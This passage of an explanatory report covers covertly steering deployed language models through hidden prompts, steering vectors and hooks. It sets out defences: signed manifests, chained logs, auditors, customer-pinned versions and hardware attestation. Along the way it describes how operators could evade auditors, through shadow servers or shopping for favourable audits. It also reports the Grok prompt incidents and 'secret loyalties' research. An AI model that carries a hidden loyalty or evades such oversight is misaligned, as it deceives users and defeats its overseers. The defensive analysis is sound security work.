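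The signature helps only if machines are set up to run nothing without one. Borg's central controller gives a job the credentials it needs to communicate with other services only after the job passes the check, even if the employee who submitted it had permission to deploy. A model server could likewise list its plug-ins, logits processors and registered hooks at startup, and stop if any were missing from the signed manifest. Code could still register a hook later, so the server would have to repeat the check while running. Google re-examines running jobs at least once a day, but daily checks could miss a vector that is active for an hour.

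Checks at startup can miss steering settings that arrive later with individual requests. Suppose a provider wants to detect prompt injection and approves the IBM plug-in that Ko and colleagues describe. The plug-in also accepts steering settings with each request, so an employee who controls the gateway could add them to requests about accounting software without deploying new code. To prevent this, the provider has to list the permitted vectors and strengths in the signed configuration and make the server reject requests that specify anything else.

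Every approval and deployment also goes into a change log. A company can make its log tamper-evident by chaining the entries together:

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the new entry, H is a hash function, and hₙ₋₁ is the fingerprint of all earlier entries. If someone alters an old entry, every later fingerprint changes, and anyone who wrote down a recent fingerprint can detect the alteration. A company can keep such a log private, unlike a public transparency log. The chain protects only the entries in the log, so the company also needs to compare the log regularly with what the servers are running.

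An outage may leave no time for these steps. Google lets developers override the check in an emergency, but they have to state a reason. The system records a snapshot of the code and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service, so people can review the change afterwards. Without an official override, engineers under pressure would probably bypass the controls and leave no record.

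Companies also have to decide how capable an attacker they want to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, based on attackers who range from amateurs to the most capable states running top-priority operations. Insiders first appear at the third level, along with criminal syndicates. The report focuses on theft of the weights, whereas covert steering requires someone to write to the system. Many measures help against both, such as reducing the number of people with access, but some only help against theft. For example, a limit on how fast data can leave a data centre makes it harder to steal a 16-gigabyte file of weights, but does not stop someone from inserting an 8-kilobyte steering vector.

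All these steps also depend on reviewers being able to trust the software they start from. Google says it often cannot apply the same review to every change outside developers make to open-source code. A provider whose engine depends on open-source packages has the same problem. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat anyone who controls a service's checkpoints, adapters or loading code as a separate class of attacker.

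### Grok's prompt changes in 2025

In May 2025 these controls failed at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's explanation that someone made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI wrote that the change, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, had circumvented its existing review process.

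The statement did not explain how this happened or name anyone, although the Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) attributes the change to an employee. Users noticed quickly because the remarks appeared in conversations about subjects such as business software. If the instruction had been as selective as the vector in the running example and applied only to questions about South Africa, users might have taken the answers for Grok's normal behaviour.

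A similar change had become public in February. Fortune (2025) reported that someone had added an instruction to Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". In a post that Willison reproduces, Babuschkin said that the employee had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation. Users could read the prompt at the time, and xAI reversed the change once they pointed it out.

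After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Most of the public evidence on how well these remedies worked comes from another failure two months later, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".

This time xAI blamed an update to code that fed into Grok, not a rogue employee. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the 7 July update brought back old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use, including one that told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The promised checks on prompt edits might not have caught this, because an edit to the code changed what the model received. A provider therefore needs to hash and log the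 finished prompt as it enters the model, as well as the file where staff write it.

xAI's process for publishing prompts had a similar weakness. Willison found that the instructions xAI blamed were missing from the history of its published prompts. He called the company's manual publishing process inadequate and recommended that the public repository update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. In November, Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI was still regularly releasing prompts for several Grok products, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed none for their leading systems.

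The monitoring team's record is harder to judge. xAI said it noticed the bad responses on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately, but the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot on X. xAI has not published enough about its review process to show whether an employee could still get round it.

### Owners, hours and urgent fixes

Several teams have to cooperate to run these controls. The serving team would maintain the inventory and the startup check, and the product and fine-tuning teams would submit their prompts and adapters for review. The security team would monitor the emergency path and hold the signing keys, because members of the serving team could approve their own hooks if they had the keys.

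Review takes up most of the recurring staff time. Suppose a provider makes 200 changes a week to the places listed in the table, and each takes 20 minutes to review. That comes to about 67 hours a week, or full-time work for nearly two engineers. Changes to a vector or adapter would take longer to review than edits to a prompt, because the reviewer has to examine the training examples and run tests.

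Setting up the system may be harder than running it. Google found adoption easier because most of its teams already shared a single code repository, build system and deployment method, and routinely reviewed code. It still needed a formal change-management team and an accountable owner in each product group. A young AI company whose researchers copy files onto servers by hand would have to change much more. The payments company Block built a comparable check on signed software. According to its *Kube Policies BinAuthz*, Block's engineers worried about whether they could distinguish a real violation from a brief fault in the checking service, and whether developers who followed the approved route would notice any disruption.

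Delay is the drawback engineers are most likely to resent. If a reviewer responds within two hours and the build and release take another hour, a prompt edit that once took a minute now takes three hours. That is tolerable for a change of tone, but not while a chatbot is posting hate speech. The quickest repair is often to restore an earlier version, which a second person has already approved and signed. A provider can let one on-call engineer do this without a new approval, and reserve the emergency override for new code.

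In a survey for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Alibaba Cloud said that it could return a deployed model to a previous version worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. A prompt or a vector should be much quicker to withdraw than a whole model because the files are small.

These procedures cover only the company that runs them. If a developer publishes its weights, each host has to control its own hooks, and a gateway has to control its own prompts and routing rules. A customer who reaches the model through both a gateway and a host is only as well protected as the weaker of the two.

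### When management orders the change

Suppose the chief executive of the company in the running example has agreed to favour one vendor. An engineer computes the vector, a colleague approves it, the security team signs it and the log records each step correctly. The controls have worked as intended, but users still receive covertly steered answers. Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Fable could also have passed every check, because it was company policy.

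Review that stops employees from changing a prompt on their own initiative does not stop a change that the owner wants. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that after Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a longstanding concern of Musk's.

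The New York Times tried to measure the cumulative effect of such changes. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July 2025, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, so management's control over the result was far from complete. Testers can use this method only if they have the old prompts, which is a good argument for keeping and publishing them.

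Research on AI and political power treats a company's leaders as possible adversaries. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn about secret loyalties, in which an AI system appears to follow its published rules while covertly serving a particular person or group. A small group that controlled such systems could use them to seize power, especially once governments and armies depended on AI. Someone planning a coup used to need the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse, but loyal AI systems could do much of the work those people did.

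Davidson and colleagues ask developers to adopt rules against building secret loyalties into models, to audit models for them, and to secure development well enough that nobody can insert one unnoticed. They also want developers to tell outsiders more about their models' capabilities and intended behaviour, and to prevent anyone, including senior executives, from gaining unsupervised access to the most powerful systems. They worry mainly about loyalties trained into the weights. A steering vector could produce a cruder version of such a loyalty for selected requests, and the operator could remove it before an audit. An audit for secret loyalties therefore needs to cover the hooks and the change log as well as the weights.

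Internal controls make an improper order harder to carry out quietly. An executive needs at least two engineers to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or report the order. The log also preserves evidence of what they did. However, least privilege reduces not only the number of staff who could sabotage the model, but also the number who would learn of an improper order from above.

Staff who learn of such an order need a safe way to report it. The Future of Life Institute scored the whistleblowing policies of nine AI companies from 0 to 10 on several criteria. OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 10 for offering a separate channel for reports about senior executives or board members, while the other seven, including Anthropic and xAI, scored 0. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta scored 10 for protecting staff who report deception of the public, regulators or outside evaluators, while OpenAI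 scored 2. The institute gives a zero when it finds no information, so some companies may have better arrangements than their scores reflect.

The law only partly protects employees who report covert steering. California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. A hidden preference for one brand of accounting software would hardly count as a catastrophic risk, so an engineer who reported it might have to rely on the company's own policy.

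Defenders of internal controls can also propose giving an outsider a part in them. An auditor could hold one of the keys needed to sign a change, so that management and staff together could not deploy it without the auditor. With 200 changes a week, the auditor would become a bottleneck unless the rule covered only sensitive changes, such as those that apply to certain requests or favour a third party. Someone would also have to be on call for emergencies, or the company would need permission to act first and justify itself within a day. Many companies would dislike letting an outsider delay their products, particularly if the outsider also worked for a competitor.

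Letting the auditor read the change log would be cheaper. The company could deploy at its normal speed, and the auditor could store the latest fingerprint each day and ask about unusual entries. In the running example, the auditor would find a vector with no public explanation, computed from examples that praise one vendor. Some users would already have followed the advice by then, but management would know in advance that an outsider would see the record.

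Management can get around either arrangement because it owns the machines. It could set up a second group of servers that do not require the auditor's signature or write to the log, and send the flagged requests there. The auditor could look for missing traffic by comparing the number of requests the company billed with the number its logged servers handled. If customers paid for 10 million requests and those servers answered 9.7 million, the company would have to account for the other 300,000. This check requires accurate billing records, which financial auditors already examine, and an auditor whom management cannot simply replace for asking an unwelcome question.

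## Giving the customer control over changes

A developer's management can evade an auditor because it owns the machines. A customer with enough money or bargaining power can remove that advantage by keeping its own copy of the model on machines the developer cannot reach and deciding when to replace it. People who favour this defence think that whoever relies on a model should control its updates. The customer does not need to judge whether the developer will behave well in future, because the developer cannot change a version once the customer has accepted it.

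Large organisations already test new releases of much of their other software before installing them widely. The case for doing so is stronger for a model that helps with medical or military decisions, where a change at the wrong moment could lead to deaths. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, argued in a court brief that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology can create an operational risk even if the vendor doesn't intend sabotage. The brief supported the US government in a dispute with Anthropic over contractual limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude. The government defended excluding the company partly by arguing that Anthropic might alter the model.

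### The Pentagon's fear of a change during an operation

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025 the Department asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but would not allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and within a week Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

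The risk assessment was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" in the middle of a military operation if it felt the Department had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or back doors. In a declaration of 17 March, he said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

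Anthropic answered with sworn declarations, including a detailed one from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. According to Ramasamy, the company hands a model over to the Department or its main contractor and then cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts either. Claude Gov includes a monitoring tool that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot intervene. The two disputed restrictions existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

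Ramasamy also explained why the company could not secretly change a model through an update. Nobody can update a Claude model like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. The cloud providers and the Department then test the new model with prompts that resemble real work, compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses, and decide whether to approve it. Anthropic does not supervise these tests and only responds to the Department's feedback and requests.

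A deployed model's weights are static, but the other parts of the serving stack can still change. If Anthropic's role ends when it hands over the model, the cloud provider, the contractor and the Department control those parts. The arrangement therefore took the power to steer Claude away from Anthropic but left it with those three parties.

The government produced no evidence against Ramasamy's account and changed its argument. Michael's next declaration, a week after the first, discussed only the risk in model updates. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". Their stated concern was now that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" alter a model before delivery to reflect the company's own moral and policy judgements. This argument is stronger than the original because cutting off the developer's access after delivery would not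 prevent such changes.

### How two courts weighed the power to alter a model

On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Much of the decision concerns free speech and due process, and the court concluded that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public. On the technical dispute, the court found it undisputed that Anthropic lacked access to deployed models. The Department did not contest that it decides when to deploy future models, and it offered no evidence that its own tests would miss a vulnerability Anthropic had planted. The court added that many defence IT vendors could try to hide unwanted functions in an update, so the danger was not specific to Anthropic.

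The ruling does not establish that the Department's tests would catch a narrow, well-hidden preference. Anthropic described the tests under oath, the government did not rebut the description, and the court decided the case on that record. Neither side had to plant such a preference and see whether the testers found it.

Anthropic had challenged a parallel designation, made under a different statute, in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. That court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The statutes' wording may explain some of the disagreement. The government had to show a risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system in the California case, while in Washington it was enough that "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Both definitions cover a product's design and manufacture as well as its operation, so a vendor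 could pose a risk under either without remote access.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Department had "ample support" for its conclusion. His summary of the reasons relies on what Anthropic does to Claude before delivery and does not mention remote alteration. He wrote that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent tasks it does not want the model to perform, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He notes, for example, that Anthropic has blocked Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons and trains it to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles and values. He also cites a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which left the Department uncertain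 whether the model would perform as needed.

The California court had considered the same kind of evidence and found it weak. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation, but the government identified no attempt to stop that use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that the company had no objection. Claude had also refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

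Anthropic trains in the restrictions that Katsas describes and acknowledges them, so they are not covert steering. But his opinion supports a broad view of customer control, in which a vendor's influence over a model's design can be a security risk even when the vendor is open about it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

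On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress's words point to different threats. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

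### What a customer needs in order to control changes

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argues that the Department should have considered less intrusive measures, including operational controls, before excluding the company. The Pentagon's deployment already had several of the controls a customer would want, and the rest are fairly easy to work out from the dispute.

The customer needs a fixed copy of the settings as well as the weights. In the running example, the weights file never changes, so a customer that froze only that file could approve an honest assistant in March and receive steered advice in April. The copy has to include the system prompt, adapters, filters, sampling rule, serving code and a list of permitted plug-ins. Recording a hash of the whole bundle lets the customer check later that a stored copy is the one it approved.

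The customer also needs time to test each update before adopting it. The old version can keep serving users while the new one answers copies of the same requests, so staff can compare the results. If the developer releases a version every 60 days and testing takes 30, the customer spends half its time on a version that the developer has already replaced, possibly one with known faults. It could let urgent security fixes through after a day, but a fix to the serving code can also carry a steering vector, so someone should at least examine the changed lines.

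Nobody outside the customer's control should be able to write to the system remotely. Blocking the developer's logins is not enough, because an automatic updater or a gateway that can attach steering settings to a request also amounts to write access. If the model searches the web or an outside document store, the people who run those services can still influence its answers.

The customer should keep its own logs of requests, answers and the model version that produced each answer, in a place the developer cannot edit. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, so the Department could not have relied on it to notice a strange pattern in Claude's answers. The logs record everything staff have asked, so the customer has to secure them as carefully as the model.

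These controls are of little use if the customer cannot realistically reject an update. A developer that cannot alter an old version can still refuse to renew its licence or supply the next version. When the Department decided to remove Anthropic's products, its chief information officer allowed 180 days to do so. A customer in a similar position would want a contract that lets it keep using an approved version for at least as long as switching suppliers would take.

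### Pinned versions, isolated deployments and self-hosting

A customer can get some of this control from a shared service, more from an isolated deployment in a cloud, and the most from running published weights on its own machines. The table uses the running example and assumes the customer has already approved an unsteered version.

| Arrangement | Who runs the machines | Who could still add the vector |
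|---|---|---|
| Pinned version on a shared service | The developer or another host | The host's staff, its management or an intruder; a gateway that diverts requests |
| Isolated deployment in a cloud | A cloud provider, with the customer or its contractor managing the deployment | The cloud provider, the contractor or the customer's own staff |
| Self-hosted open weights | The customer | The customer's own staff, or an outsider who gets code into software that the customer installs |

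A customer can pin a version by requesting a particular dated release instead of the newest one. The customer needs no hardware of its own and can use the same models as everyone else, at least until the host retires the release. Pinning protects the customer from routine updates, which can break an app whose prompts suited the older model. It does little against covert steering, because the host can still change the prompts, hooks and filters without changing the release's name. For instance, the model was still called Fable 5 after Anthropic replaced its hidden safeguard with a visible one. Most customers presumably welcomed that change, but Anthropic did not need their approval. The host's freedom to make such changes also lets it fix a security flaw for every customer at once.

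An isolated deployment, like the Pentagon's, keeps out the developer's management as well as any rogue employee or intruder on the developer's side. The cloud provider becomes the main outside party the customer must trust. The customer loses capability only while each new model waits for approval. However, the developer will probably want to protect secret weights from theft, and may let the customer use them but not inspect them.

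Isolation is also expensive, because the customer reserves machines that nobody else can use. If its staff work 40 of the week's 168 hours, it pays for 4.2 hours of machine time for every hour in which they might use the model. A shared service can use the other hours to serve other customers. Few customers have the Pentagon's bargaining power. Its agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, and the company went through 18 months of vetting to obtain clearance for classified work.

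A customer who downloads open weights can keep them indefinitely and run the model without going through a host or gateway. The hardware required varies widely with the model's size. An 8-billion-parameter model with 16 gigabytes of weights fits on a single data-centre processor. A trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, would need at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting the memory needed to handle requests. The customer also has to do without Claude and other models whose developers keep the weights secret.

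A customer that hosts the model itself must find and install every security fix and control its own staff's access to the hooks. A large developer with a security team may well do this better than a small firm. For a small firm, self-hosting could remove a fairly unlikely threat, that the developer's management will steer the model's answers, while making an ordinary break-in more likely. Self-hosting makes most sense for an organisation that already runs sensitive systems competently and has a particular reason to distrust outside hosts.

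The customer is often not the person who relies on the answer. Suppose the business that built the accounting assistant hosts the model itself and takes a commission from the favoured vendor. Its control over updates would help it steer its users, and no developer or outside host would be able to notice. A government that controls an isolated model could do the same to its own officials, which is close to the danger Davidson and colleagues describe in their work on secret loyalties. Anthropic's inability to see the Department's prompts or enforce its own restrictions reassures people worried about interference by the company, but it also makes misuse by the Department harder to detect or stop.

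### Preferences trained in before delivery

None of these arrangements removes a preference that the developer has trained into the weights. Such training is not strictly steering, because nobody changes the model while it runs, but it produces the same slanted answers. If the developer had trained the assistant to favour one accounting vendor, instead of adding a vector at layer 15, the customer would approve the biased model, record its hash and protect it from alteration. A matching hash would show only that the file had not changed since delivery, so it would not reveal the bias.

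The customer's tests may not find the preference either. Let q be the share of possible test prompts that would trigger it. If the customer draws n prompts at random, the probability that none of them does so is

(1 − q)ⁿ

A customer who tests the model with 2,000 prompts has about a 14% chance of never triggering a preference that affects one prompt in 1,000, and a 98% chance if it affects one in 100,000. Even when a prompt triggers the preference, the recommendation may look reasonable, and a tester would have no reason to question it without seeing many more like it.

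Comparing the new version with the old one helps less than it would for ordinary software. Programmers can often fix a bug by changing a few lines, so an unrelated change in behaviour looks suspicious. Ramasamy explained that a new Claude model replaces the old one entirely. Its answers will differ in many harmless ways, so a slight new lean towards one vendor would be hard to notice.

The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic was different because the Department could no longer trust the company. The Department could switch to a developer it trusted more, but it would have no better way of checking what that developer had trained into the weights.

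## Hardware attestation of the serving stack

Most people cannot run their own copy of a frontier model, so they send their questions to machines that someone else controls. Advocates of hardware attestation think users can still check what those machines are running. The server's processor signs a report on the software it has loaded, and the user's software examines the report before sending a question. Users then don't have to take the host's word for what is running, but they do have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

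Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a 2024 account of the servers behind some AI features on iPhones and Macs, makes the main argument for hardware attestation. Outsiders generally cannot verify a cloud service's promise not to record certain data, and a later version of the software may break that promise by accident. Publishing the source code does not solve this, because a phone or browser normally cannot confirm that the server runs the published version.

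Apple and the designers of most other attested AI services wanted to protect users' privacy. Defending against covert steering also involves checking whether the code that handles a request is the code that a reviewer examined. An attestation report that would expose hidden logging could also expose a hidden steering vector, but only if it covers the files that contain the vector and its trigger.

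### One attested session

*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source design for Intel processors and Nvidia H100 GPUs. The model runs inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host's administrators see only ciphertext. As the machine starts, the hardware computes hashes, called measurements, of what the machine loads. The serving program also creates a pair of keys. Users encrypt their requests with the public key, and the private key never leaves the virtual machine.

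When a user opens a session, the server collects signed evidence from the processor and the GPU. It sends both to a verification service, in this case Intel's, which returns a single signed token. The user's software first checks the signature on the token. It then compares the measurements with published values in a public log, and confirms that debugging is off and the GPU is genuine. Finally, it checks that the public key belongs to the attested machine. For this it recomputes

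H(n, pk)

where n is a fresh random number from the verification service and pk is the server's public key, and compares the result with a value inside the signed token.

Without the last check, a host could show users a genuine report from an honest server and answer their questions from another. Management could evade an auditor the same way, using a second group of servers. When the report includes the key, the other server cannot decrypt the question. If every check passes, the user's software derives a session key and sends the encrypted question through a gateway that cannot read it. The server wipes the question and its intermediate data before sending the answer.

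The prototype is less strict than the design. Its client accepts processors whose security updates are out of date. In the paper's security analysis, the measured items include the firmware, kernel and application code, but the only check listed for the virtual machine's software in the prototype is a firmware digest. That digest alone would not reveal a steering plug-in that vLLM loads later.

### What the measurements have to cover

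A measurement taken at startup describes only the machine's initial state. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains how Linux can extend the record. The kernel hashes files as programs access them and adds each hash to a protected register, which works like a chained change log, so nobody can remove an entry undetected. A steering vector loaded after startup would then be recorded, provided the kernel's rules cover that file. If the rules covered only programs, the register would include the steering plug-in but not the vector.

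Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that an administrator of Kubernetes, the software that many hosts use to manage their servers, can open a command line with full privileges inside a confidential virtual machine. In their design, a kernel module hashes the AI application itself and signs the result. A separate attestation service, running in its own TEE, releases the keys that the application needs to decrypt data only if the hash matches the user's policy, so an altered application receives no keys.

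The signed statement that Camargo proposed in August 2026 is closer to what a user worried about steering needs, since it covers the inference policy as well as the weights and code. Its timestamp matters because the same model can behave differently on two dates if someone has changed the policy in between. Camargo also outlines a deployment manifest:

M = {H(θ), H(x), H(G), H(A), H(I), H(S)}

Here θ is the weights, x the system prompt, G retrieval, A changes to activations, I the remaining inference policy and S the sampling settings. The manifest has no hash for the serving code, and the signed statement has no separate hash for the prompt or retrieval, so a provider would want to combine the two documents. Retrieval is the hardest item to fix in advance, because a provider can hash its search code and stored documents but not the web pages it will retrieve later.

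In the running example, what a user could discover depends on where the operator puts the vector and the classifier that triggers it.

| Location of the vector or trigger | What attestation would reveal |
|---|---|
| The software image, before startup | A different startup measurement |
| A file loaded while the server runs | A new entry in the runtime record, if the rules cover that file |
| Settings that arrive with each request | No changed hash; a reviewer has to notice that the code accepts such settings |
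| A file whose contents the company keeps secret | A hash that outsiders cannot interpret |

Encryption also limits where the trigger can run. The classifier has to read a question to tell whether it concerns accounting software, and only the attested server can decrypt it. So the operator has to run the classifier inside the measured software or have that software send information out, and a reviewer could find either in the code.

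Apple also makes it harder for an operator to single out one user and send that person's requests to a machine set up to steer the answers. Requests carry no information that identifies the sender, a relay run by another company hides the sender's internet address, and each device encrypts its request for only a small group of servers.

These checks do not stop an operator from including the vector and classifier in a published release. They would all pass, because the server would be running the software it reported. Someone would still have to inspect the release, work out what the vector's 4,096 numbers do and object that favouring one vendor is unfair.

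### Services that already use attestation

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the best-documented large service of this kind. Apple's own servers can run only code on a list that Apple has signed, and nobody can extend the list while the server is running. The servers have no remote shell, which administrators usually use to log in and fix problems, so an engineer could not add a PyTorch hook even during an outage. Apple protects model files against alteration in the same way as code.

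Apple publishes the measurements of this code in a transparency log, and its devices send data only to servers whose measurements match a logged release. Such logs usually arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, in which the operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash summarises the whole log. A client can confirm that a log of a million entries contains a particular release by checking about 20 hashes.

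A log operator could still show a targeted customer a different history from the one it shows researchers. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) note in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* that readers can detect this by comparing what they have seen, or that independent witnesses can do it for them. A log that only one company reads and writes offers little protection.

Apple gives itself up to 90 days after a log entry to publish the corresponding software. A steered release could therefore run for nearly three months before outsiders could inspect it, although they would know it existed. They would then have to analyse compiled programs, because Apple publishes only part of the source code. Anyone auditing PCC for steering would also need to establish whether the attestation covers settings that can change at runtime. One appendix of Apple's security guide deals with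 services that read such settings, according to ConductAtlas's copy of the guide's contents list.

*OpenPcc* objects that Apple runs the service, makes the chips and certifies them, so users who distrust Apple gain little from its signature. A report that Apple (2026) published with the accounting firm Ernst & Young partly addresses this objection. It covers the controls over how Apple provisioned PCC servers from May 2025 to April 2026, but not the model's behaviour.

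In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* described a version that runs on Google Cloud and involves more parties. Attestation of components that could leak user data if compromised now relies on at least two roots of trust (the hardware from which verification starts) made by independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the machines combine Intel processors, Google's Titan security chip and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and that Apple and Google developed an open-source host stack for outsiders to inspect. Nvidia confirms that its GPUs now run confidential inference for the service.

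In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that the service was still in preview and that its capacity and regions were undisclosed. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer. Apple alone still approves the software, so the second vendor makes forged hardware reports less likely but cannot block a release that steers users.

Other companies disclose less. According to *OpenPcc*, neither Google nor Anthropic publishes the source code or compiled programs for its design. Google's, called Private AI Compute, uses AMD processors and Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Anthropic outlined its confidential inference design in 2025. *OpenPcc* is inconsistent about both companies. It attributes remote attestation to Anthropic's design in its text but not in its comparison table, and an independent root of trust to Google in the table but not in the text. Meta has built a similar service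 for WhatsApp, called Private Processing.

| System | What the evidence covers | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| PCC on Apple's servers | All code that can run on the server | Measurements, compiled programs and some source code |
| PCC on Google Cloud | Firmware, operating systems and application code, plus a hardware ledger | Compiled programs and the open-source host stack, as Apple and Google phase them in |
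| Google Private AI Compute | The server environment, through Google's own attestation | Neither source code nor compiled programs |
| Anthropic's 2025 design | A secure enclave with a separate loader program | A high-level description |
| *OpenPcc* | Processor, GPU and, by design, the serving software | Source code |

OpenAI is at an earlier stage. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the company's Private Stack team, calls the subject an open area of exploration and lists incidents, appeals and software updates among the difficulties. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated safety review for customers whose prompts the company does not keep.

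### Secret prompts, weights and vectors

A company may want to keep some of the measured files secret, for example to protect its weights from competitors or a safeguard from people trying to evade it. The user then sees a hash without knowing what it was computed from and can confirm only, in Imamura's words, that "something with this digest is running".

In October 2026, Imamura proposed attesting a property of the secret file instead of publishing the file. This requires two programs, a builder and an auditor, that anyone can inspect and that each run in a TEE. The builder compiles the secret source code and signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the measurement of the finished program. The auditor tests the same source and signs a statement linking the source hash to the test settings and results. The user's software checks that both statements contain the same source hash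 and that the measurement in the builder's statement matches the one the server reports. The user then knows that the running program came from code with those test results, without having seen the code.

Weights can be attested without a builder. In one of Imamura's examples, an open-source server loads secret weights, hashes them and includes the hash in its report. A separate certificate gives the score that weights with this hash achieved on a benchmark. In the running example, the auditor would have to test the weights, vector and classifier together, because an audit of the weights alone would find nothing wrong. The auditor might ask the system 10,000 questions about business software and certify how often it recommended each vendor.

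A company can also run many audits and show only the favourable ones. If a biased system has a 5% chance of passing an audit whose questions the auditor draws at random, its chance of passing at least one of 20 such audits is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Imamura therefore recommends that users specify the audit settings they require. The certificate may also omit libraries that the program loads while running, so a steering plug-in could enter this way.

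So far Imamura has built only a small demonstration, in which the auditor checks a Python script for security faults. Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace the hardware, but they are currently too slow for audits of this size.

CORDE, a system by Shiina and colleagues, protects users' data, but AI agents sometimes have to send part of it to outside services, and providers may need some for safety monitoring. CORDE permits these disclosures only after recording the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read. The log runs in its own TEE, and the user checks that the inference server is writing to that same log.

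Recording these declarations raised the average time per task from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44%, across 723 agent tasks that often called outside services. The runs with and without recording both used confidential hardware, so this figure excludes the time added by confidential computing. Shiina and colleagues also compared 13,402 outgoing requests with the log and found a matching declaration for each.

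In the running example, CORDE's log would show the user if the operator sent questions to an advertising company's classifier. It would not expose a classifier and steering vector inside the server, because no user data would leave. A provider could adapt the idea by making the server log each use of a steering vector before releasing the answer. The user would then learn which answers the vector had affected, while its contents could stay secret. Reviewers would have to confirm that the measured code could not apply a vector without logging it. CORDE's automatic checks would not suffice for this, because they treat vLLM as trusted and do not analyse it.

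### Gateways and signed responses

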